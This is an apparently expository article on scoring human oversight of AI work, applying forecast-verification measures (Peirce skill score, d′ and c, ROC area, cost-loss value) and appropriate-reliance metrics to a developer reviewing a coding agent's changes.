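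Finley's forecasts did contain information, though. He correctly forecast a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one occurred, a hit rate of 55%, and raised a false alarm on fewer than 3% of the other occasions. The share of correct forecasts didn't show this because tornadoes were so rare. For the developer's agent, incorrect changes are the uncommon event, so accepting every change corresponds to never forecasting a tornado.

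The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure that November. Peirce imagined a forecaster who has infallible knowledge of a share *i* of the cases and guesses at random on the rest. If the forecaster says "yes" to a share *r* of the guesses, then

hit rate = i + (1 − i)r

false-alarm rate = (1 − i)r

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *i*, so the Peirce skill score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for anyone who accepts good and bad changes equally often, and negative for someone who accepts bad changes more often than good ones. Finley scored 0.52, while anyone who always gives the same forecast scores 0.

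The developer's score is 0.84 − 0.625, or about 0.22. In Peirce's terms, it is as if someone had told her the truth about 22% of the changes and she had accepted 80% of the others at random. This comparison shows roughly how little her decisions depended on whether the changes were correct, though it doesn't describe how she actually reads code.

The score doesn't depend on how common correct changes are, so a company can use it to compare reviewers whose agents differ in accuracy. But it weights the two kinds of error based only on how many correct and incorrect changes the agent produced. This agent produced four times as many correct changes as incorrect ones, so catching one more incorrect change raises the developer's score by 1/200, while accepting one more correct change raises it by 1/800. This four-to-one weighting may be far from the relative harm the two errors do to the company.

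### Telling good from bad, and leaning towards yes

Suppose the developer's employer asks her to be stricter, and she now accepts only the changes she rated at 95%. Her hit rate falls to 0.56 and her false-alarm rate to 0.25, so her Peirce skill score rises from 0.22 to 0.31. The score rises only because she moved the line between accepting and checking, since she is no better at reading code than before.

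Signal detection theory treats a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from their general leaning towards one answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying people who oversee AI. They distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, or how well the person can detect errors, from response bias, or how readily the person reports an error given the same apparent evidence.

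The theory assumes that each change makes some impression on the developer, from terrible to excellent. Correct changes make a better impression on average, but some incorrect changes look very good. In the simplest version, the impressions made by correct and incorrect changes follow separate normal curves with the same spread, and the developer accepts every change whose impression exceeds a fixed threshold.

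The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well she can tell correct changes from incorrect ones. The distance of her threshold from the point midway between the curves is c. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting, and a positive c that she leans towards checking. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the standard formulas to study how people respond to correct and incorrect advice from an AI:

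d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of the area under the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre. For the developer, z(hit rate) is 1.01 and z(false-alarm rate) is 0.32. Her d′ is therefore 0.69, which means the two curves overlap a great deal, and her c is −0.66, which means she leans towards accepting.

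Berger and colleagues calculate the rates only from cases in which the person's first answer disagreed with the AI's. The developer doesn't write her own version of each change first, so her rates are calculated from all 1,000 changes. Her d′ is therefore not directly comparable with theirs.

The sign of c depends on what counts as the thing to detect, so the same leaning towards acceptance can give a negative c in one paper and a positive c in another. Langer and colleagues write about detecting errors, so for them the thing to detect is an incorrect output. On that definition, the developer's hit rate is 75/200, the share of errors she caught, and her false-alarm rate is 125/800, the share of good changes she checked needlessly. Her d′ is still 0.69 and her Peirce skill score is still 0.22, but her c becomes +0.66.

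These measures can show differences between reviewers that are not visible in the usual figures. Suppose a colleague reviews the same 1,000 changes and accepts 600 of the correct ones and 50 of the incorrect ones. The colleague also makes 750 right decisions, but has a d′ of 1.35, about twice the developer's, and a c of 0. The colleague accepted 75 fewer bad changes than the developer, who accepted 125, but made 75 more needless checks. A manager who compared acceptance rates with the agent's accuracy would prefer the developer, because the colleague accepted only 65% of the work when 80% of it was correct.

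Evaluations of decision aids often focus on how accurate people's decisions are and how often they agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that neither figure shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand, and uses d′ and c to find out. If a company redesigned its review page and acceptances rose, for example, d′ and c would help it judge whether the new page helped developers recognize good changes or just made them more willing to approve changes.

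A low d′ may not be the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats the monitoring of AI as signal detection, makes overseers' ability to detect the relevant cues a precondition, and notes that problems with attention, motivation or training can make detection harder. The cues also have to exist, and even an expert may find few if the agent hands over a long change with a confident summary and no test results. The developer's 0.69 describes her performance with this agent, this interface and this mix of bugs.

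### What the equal-variance assumption hides

If the model with two equally wide curves were exactly right, d′ would stay the same when the developer became stricter. Instead, it rises from 0.69 with the lenient rule to 0.83 with the strict one. There are only 200 incorrect changes, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

But the assumption could be wrong. Incorrect changes might vary more than correct ones in how good they look, since some break the program at once and others contain one subtle mistake in otherwise excellent code. The value of d′ would then depend partly on how strict she was. We cannot test the assumption with a single record of approvals, because it gives only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and the formulas will turn any such pair into a d′ and a c.

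The Peirce skill score is simpler to calculate but no safer, because it stays constant across different degrees of strictness only if people either know the truth or guess, as in Peirce's thought experiment.

d′ can't be calculated for reviewers who accept everything, because their hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1 and z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to subtract half a case from each count, which gives rates of 799.5/800 and 199.5/200. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 changes unread would then have a d′ of 0.42. This value is above 0 only because there were more correct changes than incorrect ones, but it could be mistaken for some ability to tell them apart. The Peirce skill score is less misleading because it is 0 in this case, though accepting everything gives no evidence about whether the reviewer could tell the changes apart if they tried.

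### Several thresholds at once

Her three confidence levels allow a fuller measure of discrimination because they show what would have happened under several acceptance rules, from accepting nothing to accepting everything.

| Changes accepted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Those at 95% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Those at 95% or 80% | 0.84 | 0.625 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and joining the points gives the relative operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Outside meteorology, the R usually stands for "receiver". A reviewer who can't tell good changes from bad gets a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right. The better the reviewer is at telling them apart, the closer the curve gets to the top left corner, where the reviewer accepts every good change and no bad ones.

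The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. The three strips under the developer's curve have areas of 0.070, 0.264 and 0.346, which add up to 0.68. The AUC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for the diagonal.

Mason and Weigel (2009), in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*, explain this area (the AUC) without a graph. If each day with rain is paired with each day without, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecasts identify the wet day, with ties counting half. Mason and Weigel recommend the score for explaining forecast quality to officials and the public, because it is easy to understand that guessing gives 50%.

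The developer's 800 correct and 200 incorrect changes make 160,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect change. She gave the correct change higher confidence in 84,375 pairs and gave both changes the same confidence in 48,750. Counting half the ties gives 108,750 out of 160,000, or 0.68 again. If we showed her a random correct change and a random incorrect one, and she tossed a coin when she was equally confident in both, she would pick the correct one about 68% of the time.

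The area under the curve is lower when only approvals are recorded. The curve then has only one point between its ends, and the area is always (1 + Peirce skill score)/2, which here is 0.61. Her judgment is the same, but more pairs are tied because the record no longer shows that she preferred the changes at 95% to those at 80%. Mason and Weigel found a smaller drop of the same kind in forecasts of warm conditions in the tropical Pacific, where the score was about 93% with two forecast categories and 95% with four. A company could recover some of the lost information by adding a third button, such as "accept, but I'm not sure".

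The AUC uses only the order of the confidence levels. If the developer had said 60%, 55% and 51% instead of 95%, 80% and 50%, her AUC would still be 0.68, though her probabilities would be much too low. *Forecast verification* therefore treats the ROC as a measure of potential usefulness. The ROC shows how well somebody sorts the cases but does not measure reliability in the forecast sense.

### Should people accept work as often as it is correct?

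Calibrated trust in an agent that is right 80% of the time does not mean accepting 80% of its work. Suppose a developer knows the agent's accuracy but nothing about individual changes. If she accepts everything, 20% of her decisions are wrong. If she accepts a random 80%, 32% are wrong, because 16% of all the changes are incorrect ones that she accepted (0.8 × 0.2) and another 16% are correct ones that she checked (0.2 × 0.8).

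In general, if the agent's accuracy is p and she accepts a random share q of its work, the share of wrong decisions is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

When p is above one half, this falls steadily as q rises, so she does best by accepting everything. Stopping at q = p has no particular advantage.

Psychologists call the mistake probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one of which pays out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. People who press the better button 70% of the time win on 58% of trials, while those who always press it win on 70%. Researchers dispute how common probability matching is, and this paper's position is that it isn't the default. But people do seem to respond to machines this way. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*,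 found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. A similar study of AI agents might report the first group as well calibrated, because its reliance closely followed the system's accuracy.

The developer does know something about individual changes, but she still shouldn't aim to match her acceptance rate to the agent's 80% success rate. Under the equal-variance model, a person with a d′ of 0.69 makes the fewest wrong decisions by accepting about 98% of this agent's changes. She would still be wrong 19.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% she would get by accepting everything. Someone with a d′ of 2 should accept about 84%, and would be wrong 11% of the time. The best acceptance rate is exactly 80% only for a perfect judge, so a company that told everybody to accept 80% would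 be asking its weakest judges to be just as selective.

Berger and colleagues find the same dependence in their model of people who give their own answer before they see the AI's. A tendency to accept the AI's advice improves the final decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the best decision-maker as one who uses the available information in each case to follow whichever of the human and the AI has the better expected score. The ideal amount of reliance is how often this decision-maker follows the AI.

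How much of the agent's work the developer should accept depends on the harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on the agent's accuracy. The calculations count a needless check and an undetected bug as equally bad, but a bug in the payment code may do far more harm than the loss of an hour of her time. She might then be right to accept much less than 80%.

### Approvals are poor probabilities

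An analyst who has only approvals can still compute a Brier score by treating "accept" as a forecast of 1 and "check" as a forecast of 0. Every right decision then scores 0 and every wrong one scores 1, so the average is the share of wrong decisions. The developer scores 0.25. Accepting everything would score 0.20, and forecasting 80% every time would score 0.16.

On this scale she appears to do worse than someone who never looks at the code. Yet her decisions carry information, since 84% of the changes she accepted were correct, compared with 62.5% of those she checked. The problem is that the coding treats checking a change as certainty that it is wrong, when she gave each of the 200 changes she checked an even chance of being correct. In Murphy's decomposition, her decisions have a resolution of 0.0077, about two thirds of the 0.0119 for her stated confidence, but the coding gives them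 a reliability of 0.098, nearly twenty times worse than that of her stated confidence.

Replacing 1 and 0 with the observed frequencies of 84.4% and 62.5% would give a score of 0.1523, slightly better than the 0.1533 the reviewer earned with her own probabilities. The comparison makes the approvals look better than they should, because both frequencies come from the same 1,000 changes being scored. Even so, it shows that her decisions were more useful than a score of 0.25 suggests.

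### Why approvals can't show whether confidence is calibrated

The repaired probabilities belong to the analyst. They say nothing about what the developer believed, and many different beliefs lead to the same approvals. Here are three reviewers who sort the changes into the same groups but attach different numbers to them:

| Reviewer | Confidence in the three groups | Accepts a change if confidence is at least |
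|---|---|---|
| The developer | 95%, 80%, 50% | 70% |
| A perfectly calibrated reviewer | 90%, 75%, 62.5% | 70% |
| A very overconfident reviewer | 99%, 97%, 90% | 95% |

All three accept the same 800 changes, so they have the same hit rate, Peirce skill score, d′ and c. The overconfident reviewer does no extra harm here because their strict threshold offsets their inflated confidence. If they later adopted the developer's threshold of 70%, they would accept all 1,000 changes.

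For the same reason, a negative c doesn't prove that the developer trusts the agent too much. She may think that bugs in this project are easy to fix.

We can learn a little about calibration from approvals if we know the threshold. Suppose the company's rule is to accept a change unread only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct, and the developer follows it. If only 70% of the changes she accepted had been correct, she would have been either overconfident about some of them or unlucky. In fact, 84% of the changes she accepted were correct, compared with 62.5% of those she checked, so the rates are above and below 80%, as they should be. She passes this test even though her stated confidence was too high or too low at all three levels.

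## How should the score reflect what mistakes and checks cost?

For this agent, the Peirce skill score weights accepting an incorrect change four times as heavily as checking a correct one, regardless of what those errors cost the company. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to let users set their own weights. The model goes back at least to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings.

Suppose a council must decide whether to grit its roads tonight. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If the council does nothing and ice forms, accidents and delays cost L. If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the council should grit when the forecast probability exceeds C/L (Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

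For the developer, the bad event is an incorrect change and the protective action is a check. A check costs C, and we assume for now that it catches any error. An incorrect change that she accepts unchecked costs L. She should therefore rely on the agent when the chance of an error is below C/L.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters for this rule. If a check takes an hour and an undetected bug costs five hours, C/L is 0.2, and she should accept a change unread if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. Taking the cost of a bug as the unit, so that L = 1 and C = 0.2, her 1,000 changes would cost the company the following amounts:

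| Policy | Checks | Incorrect changes accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| The developer's practice | 200 | 125 | 165 |
| Accept only the changes at 95% | 500 | 50 | 150 |
| Perfect knowledge | 200 | 0 | 40 |

The developer loses 15 units compared with the stricter policy, all of it on the 300 changes she rated at 80%. By her estimate, each of these has a 20% chance of being wrong, so accepting them should cost the same as checking them. But 25% of them are wrong, so accepting them costs 75 units, while checking them would have cost 60.

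Her other calibration errors don't lead to wrong decisions. She is also 5 points too confident about the changes at 95%, but she should accept them whether 5% or 10% are wrong. Her largest error is at 50%, but she should check those changes whether 50% or 37.5% are wrong. Judging by the reliability term alone, calibration training should start with the changes at 50%. With these costs, it should start with those at 80%, because more accurate confidence there would change what she does.

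### Relative economic value

Relative economic value expresses a reviewer's saving as a share of the largest possible saving. The starting point is the cheaper of the two policies that need no judgment, accepting everything and checking everything:

value = (cost of the cheaper constant policy − reviewer's cost) / (cost of the cheaper constant policy − cost with perfect knowledge)

The developer's value is (200 − 165)/(200 − 40), or 0.22. Accepting only the changes at 95% would raise it to 0.31. A value of 1 means perfect decisions, 0 means no improvement on the constant policy, and a negative value means the company would do better to ignore her judgment. Meteorologists also use this measure to evaluate AI weather models, as *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does for forecasts of extreme rain.

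Both values equal the Peirce skill scores from the record of approvals. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains that this happens when C/L equals the frequency of the bad event, here the agent's 20% error rate. To prove this, let e be the error rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, and set L = 1 and C = e.

1. Accepting everything costs e per change, and so does checking everything. With perfect knowledge, she would check only the incorrect changes, at a cost of e × e. The largest possible saving is therefore e − e² = e(1 − e).
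2. Compared with accepting everything, she saves 1 − e each time she checks an incorrect change and wastes e each time she checks a correct one.
3. A share e(1 − F) of all changes are incorrect ones that she checks, and a share (1 − e)(1 − H) are correct ones that she checks. Her net saving is e(1 − F)(1 − e) − (1 − e)(1 − H)e, which simplifies to e(1 − e)(H − F).
4. Dividing by the largest possible saving leaves H − F, the Peirce skill score.

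The four-to-one weighting is right if a missed bug costs as much as five checks. If a missed bug costs 1 unit, a check costs 0.2, so catching a bug saves 0.8 units and a needless check wastes 0.2.

A given set of decisions also has its highest value at this ratio. Richardson explains why in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article about a European weather forecasting system. When both constant policies cost the same, knowing the long-run frequency doesn't help anyone choose between them, so forecasts can add the most. At very low or very high ratios, one of the constant policies becomes hard to improve on.

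### The same decisions at other stakes

The Peirce skill score stays the same when the stakes change, but the value of the developer's decisions does not:

| A bug costs as much as | C/L | Cheaper constant policy | Value of the developer's practice | Value of accepting only the changes at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 checks | 0.05 | Check everything | −2.13 | −0.63 |
| 5 checks | 0.20 | Either | 0.22 | 0.31 |
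| 3 checks | 0.33 | Accept everything | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 2 checks | 0.50 | Accept everything | −0.25 | −1.00 |

The first row might describe payment code. Even in her best group, 10% of the changes are incorrect, twice the 5% limit at these stakes, so she shouldn't accept any of the agent's work unread.

Her practice beats both constant policies only if C/L lies between the error rate among the changes she accepts (15.6%) and the error rate among those she checks (37.5%). This means a bug must cost between about 2.7 and 6.4 times as much as a check. A company that can't price a bug exactly may still be able to tell whether the cost falls in that range. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends reporting break-even prices for the same reason. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra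 defect takes up less than 600 minutes.

In many fields, losses are large compared with the cost of protection. Richardson lists estimated ratios of cost to loss (C/L) of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The error rate in the developer's best group is 0.10, so she should check everything if her C/L is below that. At the road-gritting ratio of 0.125, she should still accept that group unread.

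A record of her confidence would let the company choose a different threshold for each project, which it can't do with a record of approvals alone. AI weather forecasts show how useful this flexibility can be. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), yes-or-no forecasts of unusual warmth a day ahead had positive value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56. Using probabilities from the same system's ensemble, a set of many forecasts, widened that range to 0.01 to 0.71.

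The cost-loss model also gives the Brier skill score a practical meaning. Suppose many companies lose the same amount from a bug but have cost-loss ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they all act on the developer's stated probabilities, together they achieve a share of the possible savings equal to her Brier skill score, about 0.04. This is far below 0.22 because most of those companies have ratios at which her judgment helps little or does harm. Richardson gives a more extreme case, in which forecasts of heavy rain had a Brier skill score of only 0.06 but a maximum value of around 0.6. Because heavy rain was rare, the forecasts were worth a great deal to users with low ratios but little to anybody else.

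People may not adjust their threshold when the stakes rise. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), higher stakes did not significantly change how often participants switched to correct AI advice or kept a correct answer against wrong advice. If anything, participants with more to lose seemed to give in to wrong advice more often.

### Checks that miss errors, and checks that change nothing

Real checks miss some bugs. Richardson's general version of the model accounts for this by dividing the cost of acting by the part of the loss that acting prevents. If a check catches only 80% of errors, the developer should check when the chance of an error exceeds 0.2/0.8, or 25%, instead of 20%. Her practice then costs 180 units, because 15 of the 75 bugs in the changes she checks get through. The stricter policy of accepting only the changes at 95% also costs 180, so it no longer has an advantage. A company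 should therefore find out how good its checks are before it asks for more of them.

A reviewer also has to decide how long to look for errors. In Lijo's model, the chance that an existing error is still unfound falls exponentially with the time spent checking. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the true rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes it is ten times lower saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra missed errors. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes overall. So in this model too much trust wastes more time than too little, but anyone who scored reviewers only on their checking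 time would reward too much trust.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, and in none when they gave the true rate. The experiment shows that the effect can occur but gives no direct evidence about people.

A check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the reviewer does next. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, apply this principle in a score for language models that rely on imperfect partners. At each step of 324 simulated collaborations, they find the action with the lowest expected total cost and measure how much more the model's choice would cost. In 32 of the collaborations, no test at the start was worth its cost, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran one in 29 of them. One such test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Across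 seven models, 61 of the 108 needless tests could not have reduced later costs. A score based only on whether the final work was correct would not penalize needless tests.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Relative economic value doesn't show why a reviewer falls short of perfect decisions. The reviewer might rely on the AI too often or too rarely, or might rely on it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman separate these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They consider tasks in which a person has their own answer, sees the AI's answer and submits one of the two. The framework uses five quantities:

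- The **reliance level** is how often the person submits the AI's answer, counting only the cases in which the two answers differ.
- The **rational baseline**, R₀, is the average score from always submitting the AI's answer or always submitting the person's own, whichever is better.
- The **rational benchmark**, R, is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything visible in the case, and submits the better one.
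- The **mis-reliant benchmark**, Rᵐ, is the best average score that the ideal decision-maker could get at the real person's reliance level. To find it, we rank the cases by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be, and follow the AI from the top of the list down until we reach that level.
- The **behavioural performance**, B, is the person's actual average score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anybody could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case. Both losses are fractions of it:

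reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions. The AI is right on 60 and the person on the other 40. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, while an ideal decision-maker who could tell which questions the AI got right would get all 100. The person follows the AI 70 times, but it is right on only 45 of those. They keep their own answer on the other 30 and are right on 15, for a total of 60. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would get 90. The reliance loss is therefore 10/40, or 25%, and the discrimination loss is 30/40, or 75%. This person relies on the AI too often, but most of the loss comes from following it on the wrong questions.

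### Three experiments, reanalysed

The same pattern appeared when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. The experiment gave people 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. The questions were chosen so that the AI got 65% right, close to the 67% that people scored alone in a pilot study. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence raised people's accuracy by about 20% relative to working alone, and they did better with the AI than either did alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues took as a sign of over-reliance.

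The reanalysis also found that people relied on the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. The mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark in every condition, so reliance loss was small. Most of the large remaining gap was discrimination loss. One reason may be that each question had four options, so the person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. In those cases, following the AI did not lower performance.

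A designer should therefore try next to help people recognise which of the AI's answers are wrong. Warning them to trust it less would have gained little, even though they relied on it too much. The researchers suggest explanations that show where the AI tends to be right, not only how it reached its answer.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. According to a table in Bansal and colleagues' paper, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. The reanalysis found that always following the AI would have beaten people in every condition, and that even an ideal decision-maker could have done only slightly better than always following the AI.

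Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words, but a similar reliance loss. The reanalysis suggests that the accuracy figure helped people see when the AI was the better judge. This is a little puzzling, because a single figure for all the reviews can't show which of the AI's answers are wrong. The losses are also fractions of a very small possible gain, so modest differences in performance look large.

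In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and then revised it. There was no clear difference in accuracy in the original analysis. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first apparently improved how much people relied on the AI, but not their choice of when to rely on it.

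In the reanalysis, people also scored higher when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no. Part of this advantage comes from the payoff, one minus the squared error, which treats a yes-or-no answer as a probability of 1 or 0. The same coding made the developer's approvals look so poor. The comparison with people's unaided predictions avoids this problem, and in that comparison the AI's help improved the probabilities but not the yes-or-no answers.

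### How the two losses differ from reliability and resolution

Discrimination loss resembles poor resolution, since both arise when people can't tell good cases from bad. Reliance loss is closer to Yates's reliability-in-the-large than to reliability as a whole, because it concerns only how often people rely on the AI overall, so too much trust in one kind of work can cancel out too little in another.

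The two losses also depend on the payoff. Reliability gets worse whenever stated confidence moves away from the observed frequency, even if nobody would act differently. Reliance loss, by contrast, is zero if relying more or less often would not change the best attainable score. But neither the framework nor a record of approvals can show whether stated confidence is calibrated.

Needing the person's own answer is a more serious obstacle for a company with a coding agent, because the developer would have to write her own version of each change before seeing the agent's, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Even experiments often don't record people's own answers. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw the AI's recommendation from the start, so the reanalysis had to model each participant's own answer as a draw from the distribution of human answers to the same question.

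Discrimination loss also has two possible causes that the framework doesn't separate. People may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves.

### What could an ideal decision-maker have known?

To calculate the benchmarks, an analyst must estimate how likely each answer was to be right, given what the person could see. Counting how often the answer was right would work if the same case came up many times, but hotel reviews and code changes are nearly all unique, and each has a single outcome.

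The framework deals with this by calculating two bounds on the true benchmark. The analyst calculates the upper bound by treating the recorded outcomes as certain, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance. To calculate the lower bound, the analyst groups similar cases and lets the ideal decision-maker know only how often each answer was right within each group. Using more groups brings this estimate closer to the true benchmark but makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones, so the analyst tests the grouping on held-back data. The three reanalyses used the upper bound, and a second calculation with grouped cases supported their conclusions.

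The two bounds needn't agree about what a person is doing wrong. We can see this by adapting the framework to the developer, with checking a change as the alternative to accepting the agent's work:

| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Lowest cost | Lowest cost when accepting 800 changes | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes are incorrect | 40 | 40 | 0% | 78% |
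| The error rate in each of the developer's three groups | 150 | 165 | 30% | 0% |

With hindsight, the ideal decision-maker also accepts 800 changes, so the developer's reliance loss is zero and her only problem seems to be that she accepts the wrong ones. But perhaps nobody could have spotted some of those bugs. If the ideal decision-maker knows only what the developer's confidence reveals, no other choice of 800 changes would be better than hers. Her only problem is then that she accepts too many, and she could save 15 units by accepting only the changes at 95%.

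Larger data sets allow an approach between these extremes. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict the outcome from the information available in each case, then use its predictions as the ideal decision-maker's beliefs. They advise testing the model on data it hasn't seen and checking its calibration, since an overconfident model would make the benchmark wrong.

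Thresholds also look better than they are when they are chosen and scored on the same cases. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output people must review to keep the remaining errors within 1%. For tools that cited sources and stated their confidence, the figure was 40% with a threshold chosen with knowledge of the errors. When Ahuja set the threshold on half the cases and applied it to the other half, the figure rose to 49%, and three of the 20 configurations still exceeded the error limit. The developer's 0.31 has the same weakness, because we chose the threshold using the same changes we scored it on.

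## How do these scores compare with the appropriate-reliance metrics already in use?

Researchers who study AI advice mostly use their own metrics, which come from experiments where a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people answered before they saw the advice.

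To compare the metrics, we return to the person who disagreed with an AI on 100 questions and followed it on 70 of them. Suppose those 100 were part of a set of 300 yes-or-no questions. On the other 200, the person's first answer matched the AI's, and the person never changed it. Both were right on 180 of those and wrong on 20. Over all 300 questions, the AI is then right on 80%, the person's first answers are right on 73%, and their final answers are right on 80%.

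### Three ways to label eight patterns

Each question fits one of eight patterns, depending on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. Raees and Papangelis describe three views of appropriate reliance, which give these patterns different names:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Questions in the example | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
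|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 25 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
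| Right | Right | Right | 180 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

Papers define "over-reliance" differently, which can mislead readers. In the traditional view it is always a mistake, but in the dominance view it can be beneficial because it includes switching from a wrong answer to correct advice.

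The traditional view, which 10 of the 22 studies took, needs only the advice and the final answer:

overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 45/60 = 75%

underreliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice = 15/240 = 6%

In forecast verification, the overreliance figure is the false-alarm rate, and the underreliance figure is one minus the hit rate. The developer's overreliance figure is 62.5%, the share of incorrect changes they accepted, and their underreliance figure is 16%, the share of correct changes they checked.

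Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these rates mix reliance with coincidence. In 20 of the 45 cases of "overreliance", the person had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only disagreements in which either the person or the AI was right. Their two metrics are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

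RAIR = switches to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice = 45/60 = 75%

RSR = correct answers kept / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice = 15/40 = 37.5%

Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Another 10 of the 22 studies took this view. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of numbers the "appropriateness of reliance", which is a matter of degree. They define appropriate reliance itself by a yes-or-no test of whether the final answers are more accurate than both the person's own answers and the AI's. The person in the example fails because their final accuracy of 80% only equals the AI's.

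The remaining two studies took the dominance view of Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. This view is about whether a technology's hold over people's decisions helps or harms them, and it uses odds ratios. If N is the number of questions, *a* the number of correct answers abandoned for wrong advice and *b* the number of correct answers kept against wrong advice, then

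automation bias = [a/(N − a)] / [b/(N − b)] = (25/275)/(15/285) = 1.73

A value above 1 means that wrong advice changed the person's mind more often than not. A matching ratio compares how often the person kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they switched to the correct advice. Cabitza and colleagues called it detrimental algorithmic aversion, and a later paper from the same group calls it self-anchoring bias. Here it is (15/285)/(45/255), or 0.30, so the person usually switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right.

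*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that odds ratios are easier to interpret than RAIR and RSR and can be estimated more precisely because they use all N cases. The gain in precision is doubtful, because the 200 questions on which the person and the AI agreed contain no information about how the person responds to contradiction. If we added thousands more such questions, automation bias would approach 25/15, which is just (1 − RSR)/RSR. This ratio equals 1 when RSR is one half, whereas Campagner and colleagues state that it equals 1 when RSR is 0.

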